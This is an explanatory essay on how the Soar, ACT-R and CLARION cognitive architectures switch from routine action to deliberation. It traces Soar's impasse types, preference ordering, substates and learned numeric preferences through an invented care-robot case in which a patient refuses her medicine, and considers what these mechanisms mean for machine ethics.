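# Impasse-driven deliberation in Soar, ACT-R and CLARION, and what it offers machine ethics

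## Cognitive architectures and the switch from routine to deliberation

A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, written as software. Its memories and processes stay the same from task to task, while the knowledge they use changes. Soar, ACT-R and CLARION are three of the best-known examples. An agent built on any of them can act quickly from practised knowledge or stop and reason. The three architectures differ in what makes the agent switch between the two, which is relevant to machine ethics, the attempt to build agents whose choices respect moral norms.

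Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, explain the idea of an architecture using ordinary computers. A Macintosh can run a word processor or a spreadsheet without any change to its circuits, so the program is content for the Macintosh. The word processor is in turn an architecture for someone writing a book chapter, because its fixed set of commands works on any text. They summarise the relationship as behaviour = architecture × content. The multiplication is figurative, but it conveys that an architecture without content does nothing. Their running example is a rookie baseball pitcher. His knowledge of the rules, the batter and his own repertoire is content. The process by which he chooses between a curve ball and a fast ball is architecture, and it would work the same way for a cook choosing between two pans.

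Under that division, most moral norms are content, which a designer must supply or an agent must learn. The architecture determines when and how the agent applies those norms.

### Why one design for every task

Allen Newell (1927–1992), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, did the most to push for a single design. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the idea to his earliest programs. The Logic Theorist, which Newell wrote with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw in 1955 and 1956, could only prove theorems in propositional logic. Instead of writing more single-purpose programs, the three went on to develop the General Problem Solver, which separated the machinery for solving problems from the description of any particular problem. Newell kept returning to that separation for the rest of his career. He considered one attempt, an analogy-based system called MERLIN,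 a failure.

Newell complained to psychologists about what he called microtheories. Psychology has found many solid regularities, but each has its own small theory. For example, the time it takes to move a pointer to a target depends predictably on the target's distance and size, and the time it takes to decide whether an item was on a memorised list grows linearly with the length of the list. Nothing requires the theory of pointing to fit the theory of remembering, although the same mind does both. Lehman and colleagues compare the situation to a jigsaw puzzle for which every discipline has cut its own pieces. Newell thought the only way to find out whether the theories fit together was to try to combine them all.

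Newell wrote that "it is one mind that minds them all," a line that *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) quotes as the essence of the case for unified theories of cognition. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), he offered Soar as one example of such a theory and asked for several competing attempts. He thought ACT*, a forerunner of ACT-R, had already set the standard.

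### Memories, rules and the 50-millisecond cycle

The Common Model of Cognition is researchers' abstract description of what Soar and ACT-R have in common. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as an evolving consensus about what a humanlike mind must contain, and as deliberately incomplete because it omits whatever researchers still dispute.

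Working memory is the central short-term store, which holds the agent's current situation, goals and intermediate results. Two long-term memories connect to it. Procedural memory holds skills, meaning knowledge of what to do and when. Declarative memory holds facts, and Soar adds a separate declarative store for past experiences. Procedural knowledge applies automatically whenever the contents of working memory match its conditions. To retrieve a fact from declarative memory, the agent must first create a cue, a partial description such as "a room with a trash can in it", and the memory returns the best match. A robot can therefore store a patient's wishes in declarative memory and still act without them because nothing prompted it to retrieve them.

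Procedural knowledge usually takes the form of if-then units called production rules. When a rule's conditions match the contents of working memory, it fires, and its actions change working memory or start a movement. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives an example for a mobile robot. If the robot's goal is to pick up an object, and it can see the object and is lined up with it but not yet close enough, and nothing is in the way, the rule proposes moving forward.

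ACT-R and Soar use rules differently. In ACT-R, each rule is itself an action, and only one fires per cycle even if several match. In Soar, rules fire in parallel and each contributes to a decision. Some propose operators (candidate actions or reasoning steps), some evaluate the proposed operators, and some carry out the selected one. Soar selects only one operator at a time, so both systems still do one thing after another. ACT-R also confines working memory to a fixed set of buffers, each holding a single memory item, while Soar sets no limit on its size. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, points out that the lack of a limit makes complex agents easier to build in Soar, but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the ways in which people struggle to keep things in mind.

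Matching, choosing one action and updating working memory make up a single cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. Anderson and colleagues note that the designers of several architectures, including Soar, arrived at the same estimate. The short cycle helps ACT-R, which picks one action at a time, explain how people can do two practised tasks at once with almost no delay. In one experiment, people practised naming the pitch of a tone aloud (low, middle or high) and, separately, pressing a key for the position of a mark on a screen. Alone, the tone task took them 445 milliseconds on average and the position task 279. When both signals came at the same moment, the times were 456 and 283. In the ACT-R model of the experiment, the two tasks rarely need the central rule system at the same time, because each uses it for only one cycle, to request the response, and a tone takes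 longer to detect than a position.

The 50-millisecond figure describes human cognition. Soar on a modern computer can run hundreds to thousands of times faster, according to Laird, who treats 50 milliseconds per decision as the speed a robot needs to keep up with the world. Newell called the step at this level a "deliberate act". *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) equates that act with the 50-millisecond cycle, while Laird puts it at about 100 milliseconds. On either figure, a "deliberate act" in Newell's sense is a single choice, and most such choices involve no deliberation in the everyday sense.

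In the Common Model, planning and other complex behaviour come from long runs of ordinary cycles, not from a special module. If that is right, an agent uses the same machinery to reason as to act from habit, but runs it for longer, and we need to explain why it reasoned instead of just acting. Not all designers agree that the machinery should be the same. Laird contrasts Soar on this point with CLARION, which has a separate subsystem for monitoring and regulating the rest.

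### The three projects

Soar began at Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, wanted a system in which knowledge of a task would by itself produce a sensible method for solving it. The first version, from 1982, was called SOR, for state, operator and result. A year later its builders added the feature most relevant here, which is that the program automatically sets up a subgoal whenever it reaches an impasse, a point at which its knowledge does not let it select or apply an operator. Soar is meant mainly for building capable agents, and programmers have used it in more than 20 real-world robots as well as in simulations and games. Laird, who still leads the work, has graded Soar against a list of capabilities that a general agent should have, giving it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". He adds that after 40 years some essential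 elements still seem to be missing. Both "no" grades, for a sense of self and for common-sense knowledge, seem to be problems for a system meant to handle moral situations.

The psychologist John Anderson and a large community around him developed ACT-R, mainly to explain human behaviour. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) trace the architecture from a 1973 model of human memory, through the ACT theory of 1976, which added procedural memory, and ACT* in 1983, to the first ACT-R in 1993. The name stands for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational. "Rational" refers to the working assumption that when several mechanisms could explain a behaviour, the one that would perform best is the most likely. A typical ACT-R model performs a task that human subjects also perform, and researchers compare its timing and errors with theirs. One such model drives a simulated car and, when given knowledge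 of how to dial a telephone, predicts how much dialling disturbs the driving. When several rules match at once, ACT-R generally fires the one with the highest utility, a number learned from experience.

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has developed CLARION since the 1990s. It is based on the distinction between implicit processes, which are intuitive and hard to put into words, and explicit ones, which follow rules that a person can state. Every part of CLARION has a lower level of trained neural networks for implicit processes and an upper level of symbolic rules for explicit ones. The project's stated aims are to build agents and to understand human thought, with a special interest in learning that starts as intuition and only later becomes a rule. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) writes that CLARION accounts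 for more psychological data than any other architecture, though this is his judgement of his own system. He also acknowledges faults, including that the interaction between the implicit and explicit levels is still too limited. A switch from intuition to reasoning would have to take place through that interaction.

### Routine, deliberation and four questions

An agent acts by routine when the knowledge its situation calls up is enough to choose and carry out the next action directly. It deliberates when it takes further steps to work out what to do before acting, such as imagining the result of each option or searching its memory for a similar case. The trigger is the event or signal that moves it from routine to deliberation.

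Sun uses Daniel Kahneman's labels, the fast, instinctive System 1 and the slow, logical System 2, for his implicit and explicit processes. Laird tried the same mapping on Soar and found that it fits badly. Kahneman classes reading a billboard and adding two numbers as System 1 activities, yet in Soar each takes several decisions and several retrievals from long-term memory. Speed and effort are therefore poor guides to whether an agent has deliberated. It is safer to compare the mechanisms, using four questions.

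- What signal starts deliberation?
- Where does the reasoning happen?
- What ends it?
- What does the agent learn from it?

The signal determines which situations the agent deliberates about. The place where it deliberates matters because an agent should not carry out an action by accident while reasoning about it, and because a designer who wants to inspect the reasoning has to know where to find it. Deliberation has to end because circumstances change in the meantime. If a patient falls asleep while a robot is still weighing its options, the robot has in effect chosen one. Learning matters because an agent that turns the outcome of its reasoning into a habit will not reason the next time, which is efficient if the outcome was right but worrying if it was wrong.

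This also gives designers of ethical machines a reason to care about the switch. A robot cannot deliberate about ethics before every movement, but if it never does, it will follow its routine even when the routine is wrong. The trigger for deliberation, more than any list of principles, therefore determines which situations the robot treats as moral problems. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) argues that built-in needs and motives are central to keeping a system in line with human values. He may well be right, but even an agent with excellent motives needs a way to recognize that a case is not routine.

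In an invented case that illustrates these questions, a care robot brings a patient her scheduled dose of medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can remind her again, leave and come back later, or notify a nurse. Three norms require it to protect her health, respect her refusal, and keep her affairs private. Reminding her again serves her health and tells nobody, but it presses her after she has already said no. Leaving respects her refusal and her privacy, but she would take the dose late and perhaps miss it. A nurse could look after her health and talk with her about the refusal, but the robot would first have to tell the nurse about it. No option satisfies all three norms, so this is a norm conflict. The robot does not know why she refused, how much harm a few hours' delay would do, or whether she would mind the nurse knowing.

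## How Soar detects that it cannot decide

A Soar agent starts to deliberate when its fixed decision procedure fails to select an operator, or selects one that the agent cannot carry out straight away. Soar has no component for recognising hard or moral cases, so whether a care robot built on it would stop to think about its patient's refusal depends on which operators its rules propose and what those rules specify about them.

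### The decision cycle

The Soar manual divides each cycle into five phases: input, proposal, decision, application and output. In the input phase, new sensor data enter working memory. For the robot, these include the patient's refusal. In the proposal phase, the matching rules draw conclusions (the dose is now late) and propose and evaluate operators. Each change to working memory may cause more rules to match, so Soar repeats the matching and firing until no rule is left to fire or withdraw, a point the manual calls quiescence.

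The decision phase begins only after every matching rule has fired. *Soar*, the 1987 paper that set out the architecture, explains that this is why going back to the rules would not help. An impasse therefore means that the agent's rules, taken together, do not settle the choice. The agent may still have the missing knowledge in declarative memory, where no rule has yet prompted it to look.

When the procedure does select an operator, application rules carry it out, for example by creating a motor command that the output phase sends to the robot's body. The changes these rules make to working memory persist, but a preference lasts only as long as the rule that created it still matches. Suppose the robot has just selected leaving, and the patient reaches for the medicine after all. The rule that proposed leaving stops matching, so its proposal disappears and Soar drops the operator at once.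 Soar then waits until the next decision phase to select another.

### Preferences and the order in which they count

Soar has ten kinds of preference, counting two forms of indifference as one. Rules create preferences independently and put them in a separate preference memory. Other rules cannot read that memory, but Soar also copies the acceptable preferences into working memory so that rules can test which operators are candidates. This lets a designer write a privacy rule without knowing what the health rules contain, but it also means that no rule can test whether another has created an opposing preference. Only the decision procedure processes the preferences together, in eight steps.

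| Step | Preference | What the procedure does | How it can end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | Looks for an operator that the agent must select to achieve its goal | A single required operator wins. Two or more, or one that a rule also prohibits, raise a constraint-failure impasse |
| 2 | Acceptable | Collects the operators that rules have proposed | |
| 3 | Prohibit | Removes operators that the agent cannot select if it is to achieve its goal | |
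| 4 | Reject | Removes operators that a rule has declared not to be candidates | A single survivor wins. If there is none, a state no-change impasse follows |
| 5 | Better, worse | Removes every operator that is worse than another candidate | A single survivor wins. If there is none, a conflict impasse follows |
| 6 | Best | Keeps only the operators marked best, if there are any | A single survivor wins |
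| 7 | Worst | Removes operators marked worst, unless all of them are | A single survivor wins |
| 8 | Indifferent, numeric | Checks whether the remaining operators are all mutually indifferent | If they are, Soar picks one by a preset method. If not, a tie impasse follows |

A designer could easily miss the difference between prohibit and reject, since both remove an operator from the list. Step 1 checks required operators only against prohibitions, so a rejection doesn't stop Soar from selecting a required operator. Someone who wants the robot never to restrain a patient should therefore write that norm as a prohibition. If another rule then requires restraint, Soar stops with a constraint failure. If the norm were written as a rejection, the robot would restrain the patient.

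A better preference also outranks a best one, because step 5 comes first. If one rule marks leaving as best and another marks notifying the nurse as better than leaving, Soar eliminates leaving. The manual calls this counterintuitive but argues that knowledge about how two options compare should count for more than knowledge about one alone.

Soar selects a lone candidate at step 4 regardless of its other preferences, including a worst preference. An agent whose rules propose only one action will therefore never reach an impasse over which action to select.

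### The impasses in the care-robot case

The robot can remind the patient again, leave and come back later, or notify a nurse. Suppose first that it knows a short delay is harmless with this medicine. One rule rejects a further reminder because she has already refused. Another marks leaving as better than notifying a nurse. Step 4 removes the reminder and step 5 removes notifying a nurse, so the robot leaves, having taken her refusal into account without deliberating.

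Without the second rule, two candidates, leaving and notifying, reach step 8. No rule has compared them or stated that the choice between them does not matter. This is a **tie**: two or more candidates remain after all the filters, and they are not all mutually indifferent. The 1987 paper justifies this condition on the grounds that Soar may choose at random when it has positive knowledge that the choice is unimportant, and the lack of a rule does not provide that knowledge. The current manual applies this strictly, so if A is indifferent to B and B to C, a rule still has to state that A is indifferent to C.

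For a **conflict**, suppose each of the robot's three norms contributes one comparison. The health rule makes reminding better than leaving, because she might still take the dose on time. The rule about respecting refusals makes notifying the nurse better than reminding, because the nurse could discuss the refusal instead of pressing her. The privacy rule makes leaving better than notifying the nurse. No two of these comparisons contradict each other, but together they form a circle in which every option is worse than another. Step 5 therefore removes all three, which is the condition for a conflict. Two rules that rank the same two options in opposite ways also cause a conflict if there are no other candidates.

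A third candidate can change the result. If a health rule ranks the nurse above leaving, the privacy rule ranks leaving above the nurse, and no rule compares either with reminding, Step 5 removes the two contested options and selects reminding as the only one left. The robot presses the patient again, without an impasse, because its rules disagreed about the other two options. The source code for Soar 9.3.2 still contains the previous rule in disabled form. Under that rule, a direct contradiction between two candidates raised a conflict impasse even if an uncontested third was available. The 1987 semantics would also have stopped the agent here. The newer rule is probably an improvement for most tasks, since an agent with an undisputed option can continue its work, but it removes a useful warning for an ethical agent.

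A **state no-change** impasse arises when no candidate is left after step 4, either because no rule proposed an operator or because rules prohibited or rejected every operator proposed. The robot reaches this impasse if its designer writes the three norms as rejections, so that the health rule rejects leaving, the refusal rule rejects reminding and the privacy rule rejects notifying the nurse. A **constraint failure** arises when rules require more than one operator, or require and prohibit the same one, as when the health rule requires another reminder and the refusal rule prohibits it.

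So the same disagreement among norms can raise any of these four impasses, depending on which preferences the designer uses to express it. If the designer marks the option each norm supports as best, the result is a tie. The name of the impasse describes how the decision procedure failed, which is useful for debugging, but it is a poor guide to what kind of moral problem the agent has met.

The fifth impasse, **operator no-change**, arises after Soar has selected an operator. According to the manual, it occurs if either no further rules match in the application phase or the next decision phase does not select a new operator. A robot that selects "notify the nurse" will reach this impasse if it has no rule for finding her, but also if it knows what to do and is still halfway down the corridor. Laird notes that some actions take several cycles in the outside world, and that the usual response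 is then to wait. The agent therefore needs knowledge to tell whether it does not know how to proceed or has not yet finished acting.

### Why the sources disagree on the number

Soar has one impasse mechanism, but the number of impasse types depends on how they are grouped. The manual's overview lists three: no operator to select, several operators and no way to choose, and an operator that the agent cannot apply. Its detailed account lists four: tie, conflict, constraint failure and no-change. It then splits no-change into state and operator versions, which makes five. Laird's list of three combines tie and conflict and omits constraint failure.

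A programmer can use Soar's *decide* command to check which operator the agent would select next. If the agent would not select one, the command reports "tie", "none", "conflict" or "constraint", the four failures that the decision procedure can detect while it is choosing. Operator no-change is not among them because it occurs only after an operator has been selected.

The 1987 paper also lists four types of impasse, but not the same four: tie, conflict, no-change and rejection. At that time Soar selected problem spaces (the sets of states and operators relevant to a task) and states as well as operators, and it kept each choice in its own slot until something displaced it. A rejection impasse arose when a rule rejected the current choice and no viable candidate remained to replace it, typically after the agent had tried every alternative and found none adequate. In the present system, an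 agent whose rules have rejected every operator reaches a state no-change impasse. Constraint failure could not occur in 1987 because that version had no require or prohibit preferences.

Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, keep the four older types of impasse and sort them into pairs. In no-change and rejection the agent has nothing it can select, while in tie and conflict it has too many options. The 1987 paper instead attributes conflict to inconsistent information and the other three to incomplete information. According to its footnotes, the Soar project then had little experience with conflict impasses and little confidence in its treatment of them. Conflict is the impasse most obviously relevant to clashes between norms, but it started out as the least tested, and Soar's developers later changed the condition that raises it.

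Soar now reaches an impasse in some situations where it previously did not. In 1987, it treated two operators that were both marked best as mutually indifferent and picked one at random. Today they tie unless other preferences separate them. If a health norm and a privacy norm each mark a different action as best, the current version reaches an impasse instead of picking one at random.

### How learned numbers remove a tie

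All the preferences in these examples are symbolic. A numeric preference attaches a number to an operator. In an agent that learns from reward, the number is an estimate of how much reward will follow from selecting that operator. Several rules can each contribute a number, and Soar adds them up.

Suppose that, in the tie between leaving and notifying the nurse, the robot has learned from earlier refusals a value of 0.61 for leaving and 0.60 for notifying. Steps 1 to 7 are unchanged, and both candidates reach step 8, which checks whether they are mutually indifferent. According to the manual, a numeric preference "includes a unary indifferent preference", meaning that the operator is as good or as bad a choice as the alternatives. Both operators therefore pass the check, and Soar selects one without an impasse. In the source code, too, a candidate with a numeric preference passes without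 any pairwise comparison.

The size of the gap does not affect the check. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 would pass, and so would two equal values. Soar has no threshold below which two options count as too close to decide between, and a designer could not easily add one with an ordinary rule, since rules cannot read numeric preferences.

The numbers do affect which operator Soar picks, but how much they do so depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the patient. Soar's *exploration.h File Reference*, which documents the code of version 9.3.2, gives the calculations. Under the default policy, called "softmax", an operator's chance is its value divided by the sum of the values, so the robot leaves with probability 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.60), or 50.4%. (Outside Soar, "softmax" usually means the exponential formula that Soar calls "boltzmann".) Under the "boltzmann" policy, each operator's chance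 is proportional to e^(value / temperature). At the default temperature of 25, the robot leaves 50.01% of the time. Under "epsilon-greedy", Soar picks the operator with the highest value except in a fraction of decisions, 10% by default, when it picks at random from all the candidates. The robot then leaves 95% of the time.

The Soar manual's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* recommends replacing the default policy, "softmax", with one of the other two whenever learning is on. One reason to do so is how softmax treats bad outcomes. According to the page on the *decide* command, if softmax encounters a value of zero or less, it chooses among the candidates with equal probability, so an action with a learned value of −5 would be as likely as any other. The 9.3.2 code instead gives such an action no chance as long as another has a positive value, so a designer would do well to test the installed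 version.

A gap of 0.01 is also tiny compared with the effect of a single experience. In one of the two learning methods that Soar offers, known as Sarsa, the update after each choice is

change = α × (reward + γ × value of the next operator − current value)

where α, the learning rate, is 0.3 by default and γ, the discount on future reward, is 0.9. Suppose the robot leaves, receives a reward of 0.5, and next selects an operator with a learned value of 0. The change is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.61) = −0.033, so the value of leaving falls to 0.577 and notifying the nurse is now ahead. One middling result has reversed the order.

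The numbers need not reflect experience. Programmers commonly give learning rules an initial value of zero, and Soar can generate such rules from a template as the agent meets new situations. A zero that has never been updated still counts as a numeric preference, so it removes the tie just as a well-tested value would. An agent can therefore lose its reason to deliberate before it has learned anything.

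Among selection failures, numeric preferences can prevent only ties, and they do not prevent every tie. If even one remaining candidate has no numeric preference and nothing else marks it as indifferent, the tie stands. For example, the robot will stop if it is given a new option, such as telephoning the patient's daughter, that has no learned value. Soar considers numeric preferences too late in the sequence for them to affect constraint failures, state no-change impasses or conflicts, or to restore an operator that an earlier step has removed.

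Laird explains that Soar considers numeric preferences last so that designers do not have to rely on learning to keep the agent out of danger. If rules or human advice identify an action as dangerous, the agent excludes it from the start, and reward affects only the choice among the remaining actions. He expects this to make learning faster and less risky. His example is a robot that learns from reward how fast to approach an object, while fixed rules prevent collisions from the first day.

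Some early evidence suggests that symbolic rules can speed up learning. *Soar-RL* (Nason and Laird, 2004), which introduced reinforcement learning into Soar, describes an agent trained on the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals form a majority on either bank. The agent received +1 for success and −1 for failure. In a second version, a symbolic rule gave a worst preference to any move that reversed the previous one. The agent learned considerably faster, and the scale needed to plot the number of moves per run shrank from 250 to 45. This experiment covered only one small puzzle and did not test safety. The safety claim rests on the order of the steps, which guarantees that no amount of reward can bring back an operator that a rule has prohibited.

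However, the choices that symbolic knowledge leaves open include the ties that would otherwise have made the agent deliberate. Laird argues that learned values are the right way to settle these choices, and he is surely right about how fast a robot should approach. His argument is harder to accept when the robot must choose whether to tell a nurse about a patient's refusal. A designer who wants the robot to deliberate about that choice has to leave at least one of the operators involved without numeric preferences.

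## What Soar does inside a substate

When an impasse arises, Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent reasons about the choice or action that stopped it. The agent uses the same rules and decision procedure there as it does for acting, but it can take further steps before it commits itself.

### What the substate contains

The first state in working memory, the topstate, holds the agent's perceptions and the commands to its body. Each substate has a link to the state above it, its superstate, and starts with little more than a description of the problem. The 1987 paper *Soar* describes a version in which this description included the type of impasse and the candidates involved. For the care robot that cannot choose between leaving and notifying a nurse, the description would be "tie" and the names of the two options.

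Rules in the substate can read everything in the states above through the link, such as the patient's refusal and the time the dose was due. Laird explains that the substate also has its own preference memory and its own buffers for retrieving facts and past experiences. The robot can therefore look up the medicine and compare options without disturbing the topstate.

A substate has no direct connection to the sensors or motors. Sensor data arrive in the topstate, and motor commands must leave from there, so that reasoning in the topstate can monitor all the agent's interactions with the outside world. A designer who wants to check commands before they reach the motors therefore only needs to monitor the topstate.

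Imagining an action can still be unsafe, because rules in a substate can also write to the states above, which is how the agent benefits from its reasoning. Laird calls the structures that these rules create or change there the results of the substate. A result can be a preference or a motor command. To imagine notifying the nurse, the robot has to work on a copy of the situation inside the substate. If a badly written rule put the message in the topstate instead, the robot would send it while still considering whether to.

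Preferences that a substate produces are as temporary as any others. If the robot prefers leaving partly because the patient looks comfortable, and she then shows signs of pain, the preference disappears and the tie may return.

### Choosing by imagining the results

To resolve a tie, the agent needs a reason to prefer one candidate, which it can often find by looking ahead. Laird's example is a robot that has to reach a distant room and could start by entering any of several adjacent ones. In the substate, it simulates being in each adjacent room, then either rates the rooms by how close they are to its destination or keeps planning until it finds a complete path.

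The 1987 paper works through the procedure on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one gap. At one point Soar can move a tile down, left or right, and no rule favours any of these moves, so they tie. In the substate, rules propose one evaluation operator for each move. They also mark the three evaluations as indifferent, because otherwise choosing which to evaluate first would cause another tie, and so on without end. Soar then tries each move on a copy of the board in a further substate. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile into its final position, −1 if it takes a tile out of that position, and 0 if the tile is out of place both before and after. Moving down scores 1, and the other two moves score −1. Rules turn these scores into preferences that break the tie, and Soar moves the tile down on the real board.

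The care robot can do the same with leaving and notifying, since a rule has already rejected another reminder. Its designer has to supply rules that predict each action's outcome and a rule that rates the outcomes. Suppose the rating is the number of norms an outcome breaks, and "leaving" means coming back in an hour.

1. Soar creates a substate for the tie. Rules there propose evaluating each option, and Soar picks one evaluation at random, say that of leaving.
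2. No rule can rate leaving immediately, so the evaluation itself reaches an impasse and Soar creates a second substate below the first.
3. In the second substate, the robot copies the relevant facts and retrieves the medicine's record, which allows the dose to be up to four hours late. It then applies "leave" to the copy. After an imagined hour the dose is late but harmless, nobody has pressed the patient, and nobody else knows of her refusal. The score is 0.
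4. The robot evaluates notifying in the same way. The patient's health is safe and nobody has pressed her, but the nurse now knows. The score is 1.
5. A rule compares the scores and adds a preference to the topstate that makes leaving better than notifying. Soar removes the remaining substate, and the robot leaves.

The choice is only as good as the predictions and the rating. If the medicine can be delayed by no more than thirty minutes, each option breaks one norm. In the eight puzzle, equal scores led to an indifferent preference, so with the same rules the robot would choose at random between endangering the patient's health and betraying her confidence.

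It is arguably worse if the robot finds no record of the medicine and cannot rate leaving at all. When an evaluation failed to settle a tie, the 1987 default rules made all the tied options indifferent so that problem solving could continue. That is sensible for a puzzle, but a care robot needs a different default, because this one treats missing knowledge as if it were knowledge that the choice is unimportant.

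The order of evaluation can matter too. Suppose the designer replaces the scores with a simpler rule that rejects any option whose imagined outcome breaks a norm. The medicine can again wait only thirty minutes, and the robot evaluates leaving first and rejects it. Only notifying the nurse remains, so Soar selects that option at once, before the robot has imagined how it would affect the patient's privacy. If the robot had evaluated notifying first, it would have rejected that option and left. Stopping early saves time, but a designer who wants the robot to consider both options should let it finish scoring them before any rule adds a preference to the topstate.

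### Methods that nobody programmed

If Soar looks ahead in this way at every move of the eight puzzle, the result is steepest-ascent hill climbing, a well-known method that always takes the step that improves the position most. Soar's builders had given the system a way to score positions and a rule to prefer moves that led to better ones, but they had not written a hill-climbing procedure. Different knowledge produces a different method. If Soar can recognise a solution but cannot score the positions on the way to it, it follows one line of moves as far as it can before trying another, which is depth-first search. If its knowledge also includes an opponent who makes every other move, the result is minimax, a standard method for two-player games that assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible.

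Researchers call these weak methods because they need little knowledge of the task. The 1987 paper reports that Soar had reproduced essentially all the familiar ones, including breadth-first search, alpha-beta search and means-ends analysis, which picks actions that reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal. Most of these methods ran on several small tasks. By then, the tasks Soar had attempted included the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, tic-tac-toe, and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

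The claim that nobody programmed these methods needs some qualification, because many of them required extra rules, for example to limit how far ahead Soar looked. None of these rules laid out the method as a sequence of steps. Impasses were not always involved, since a task with a single operator produces generate-and-test (make a candidate solution, check it, repeat) without any tie to break. A few methods, including one form of analogy, worked on only one task.

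The largest early demonstration, R1-Soar, drew on the knowledge of R1, a program Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. The first version covered about 16% of what R1 did. With no expert rules to guide its choices, it needed 1,731 decision cycles for one small configuration task, or about 29 minutes on the hardware of the time. Adding two rules cut this to 243 cycles, and adding eight more cut it to 150, because the rules replaced most of the search. How long a Soar agent deliberates therefore depends heavily on which rules it has, and is a poor guide to how much is at stake.

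In 1987 Soar could not yet interact with an outside environment, so the early demonstrations did not test what happens when the world changes while an agent is thinking.

### Carrying out an abstract operator

An agent also needs a substate when it has chosen an operator but has no rule that carries it out directly. If the robot selects "notify the nurse", an operator no-change impasse results, and rules that recognise it can propose smaller operators, such as finding her, going to her and giving her the message. Going to her may in turn require a substate with operators for moving and turning. Laird gives the example of moving a block, which breaks down into picking it up and putting it down, and then into individual movements of the arm and gripper.

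Soar selects each step of this breakdown using whatever knowledge applies at the time, instead of storing the steps as a fixed plan. If the nurse comes round the corner, for example, the robot can skip the search for her. Soar can also plan and retrieve information from memory in the substate.

Sometimes the agent knows how to apply the operator, but not in the present situation. Rosenbloom and colleagues show this with the subtraction 22 − 3. Soar selects the operator that writes the answer in the right-hand column, but the operator cannot apply because 3 is larger than 2. By default, Soar then searches in a substate for a situation in which the operator would apply. It borrows from the left-hand column, which turns the 2 into 12, and the operator writes 9. A similar hierarchy of steps, including borrowing, had to be programmed into an earlier implementation of subtraction, but here it arose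 from the impasses.

That default is worrying for a care robot. Suppose a designer makes the patient's consent a condition for applying "give the dose", and the robot selects the operator although she has refused. The robot would then search for a situation in which she no longer refuses, and might well start to pressure her. The designer should instead use her refusal to prohibit the operator, so that Soar does not select it.

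### Nested substates and how they end

A substate can reach another impasse, which creates a further substate, and the substates form a stack. The look-ahead about the medicine needed two levels, and a complicated task may need many more. Soar keeps checking whether it can make a decision at any level. When a decision becomes possible at a higher level, Soar removes all the substates below that level and keeps only their results.

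Most directly, an impasse ends when the substate produces a new preference, as when the robot concludes that leaving is better. An impasse can also end because the world changes. In Laird's example, an agent building a tower cannot decide which of several blocks to move until a person takes away all but one. The agent then selects the only remaining proposal. Likewise, if the patient reaches for her medicine while the robot is still imagining the nurse's reaction, the proposals to leave and to notify disappear. The robot can then help her with the dose without having reached a conclusion about her privacy. According to the 1987 paper, the architecture defines when a goal ends but has no concept of whether it succeeded.

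The third possibility is a forced choice. Reasoning in a substate takes time, and Laird notes that the agent can monitor how long it has spent there and settle for a worse or even random decision. A designer can implement this with a rule that adds the missing preference when time is short. For the care robot, a random choice seems hard to defend because one option is easier to reverse. If the robot leaves now, it can still notify the nurse in ten minutes, but once it has told her, it cannot take the information back. Leaving is therefore probably the better fallback, unless the medicine is urgent.

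Soar discards the intermediate reasoning however the impasse ends. If the hospital later wants to know which outcomes the robot considered, the robot's working memory will no longer contain them, so the designer has to arrange a separate record.

Some substates involve no deliberation, so counting substates would overstate how often a robot deliberates. For example, Soar creates a substate while the robot is still on its way down the corridor to the nurse, when it only has to wait until its sensors show that it has arrived. The robot still needs some knowledge of how to wait, because if no rule proposes an operator in the substate, Soar reaches another impasse and creates another substate. Soar came with 52 default rules in 1987, and with 55 by 1991, partly to stop agents from piling up empty substates in this way.

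### Asking a human

An agent can also resolve an impasse by asking someone. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, which controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. Whenever it reaches an impasse in a task, it asks its instructor what to do, and it never searches for a solution by itself. Some earlier systems instead had the instructor approve every step. Because impasses trigger its questions, Instructo-Soar asks less as it learns more.

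In one lesson the instructor tells the robot to pick up a red block, which it does not know how to do. It asks, and the instructor tells it to move to the yellow table and then move its arm above the block. The arm is too low for that, so the robot reaches another impasse and the instructor tells it to raise the arm first. After the last step, the robot guesses the goal of "pick up" from what has changed, and the instructor can correct the guess. If the robot has learned two ways of doing something and cannot choose between them, it asks which to use. It remembers the answer but does not work out why that option is better.

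Huffman and Laird set out 11 requirements for an agent that people can teach flexibly, and Instructo-Soar met seven of them fully or partly. In a scenario of 100 instructions, it showed 17 of its 18 abilities, such as learning from conditional instructions, and learned about 4,700 new rules. The simulated world was simple, with no noise and nothing hidden from the robot. Even there, the robot did nothing else for 304 decision cycles, about 11 seconds, while it went back over the whole lesson on picking up a block to work out why each step was necessary. Going over one step at a time during later attempts reduced the longest pause to 75 cycles, but the robot then needed more attempts to learn the task in general form.

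The agent's handling of prohibitions is more relevant to ethics. When the instructor tells it never to grasp green blocks, the agent simulates grasping one, finds nothing wrong with the result, and asks why. If the instructor explains that green blocks are explosive, the agent learns to avoid grasping anything explosive. If the instructor only replies "Trust me", it learns to avoid grasping only green blocks.

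Even with the explanation, the robot does not anticipate every way of breaking the rule. If an instructor leads it through the individual movements without using the word "grasp", it closes its gripper around an explosive block, recognises that it has reached a bad state, and lets go. It also learns not to close the gripper in that situation again. Correcting a violation afterwards is tolerable in a simulation, but a robot that has disclosed a patient's refusal cannot take the disclosure back.

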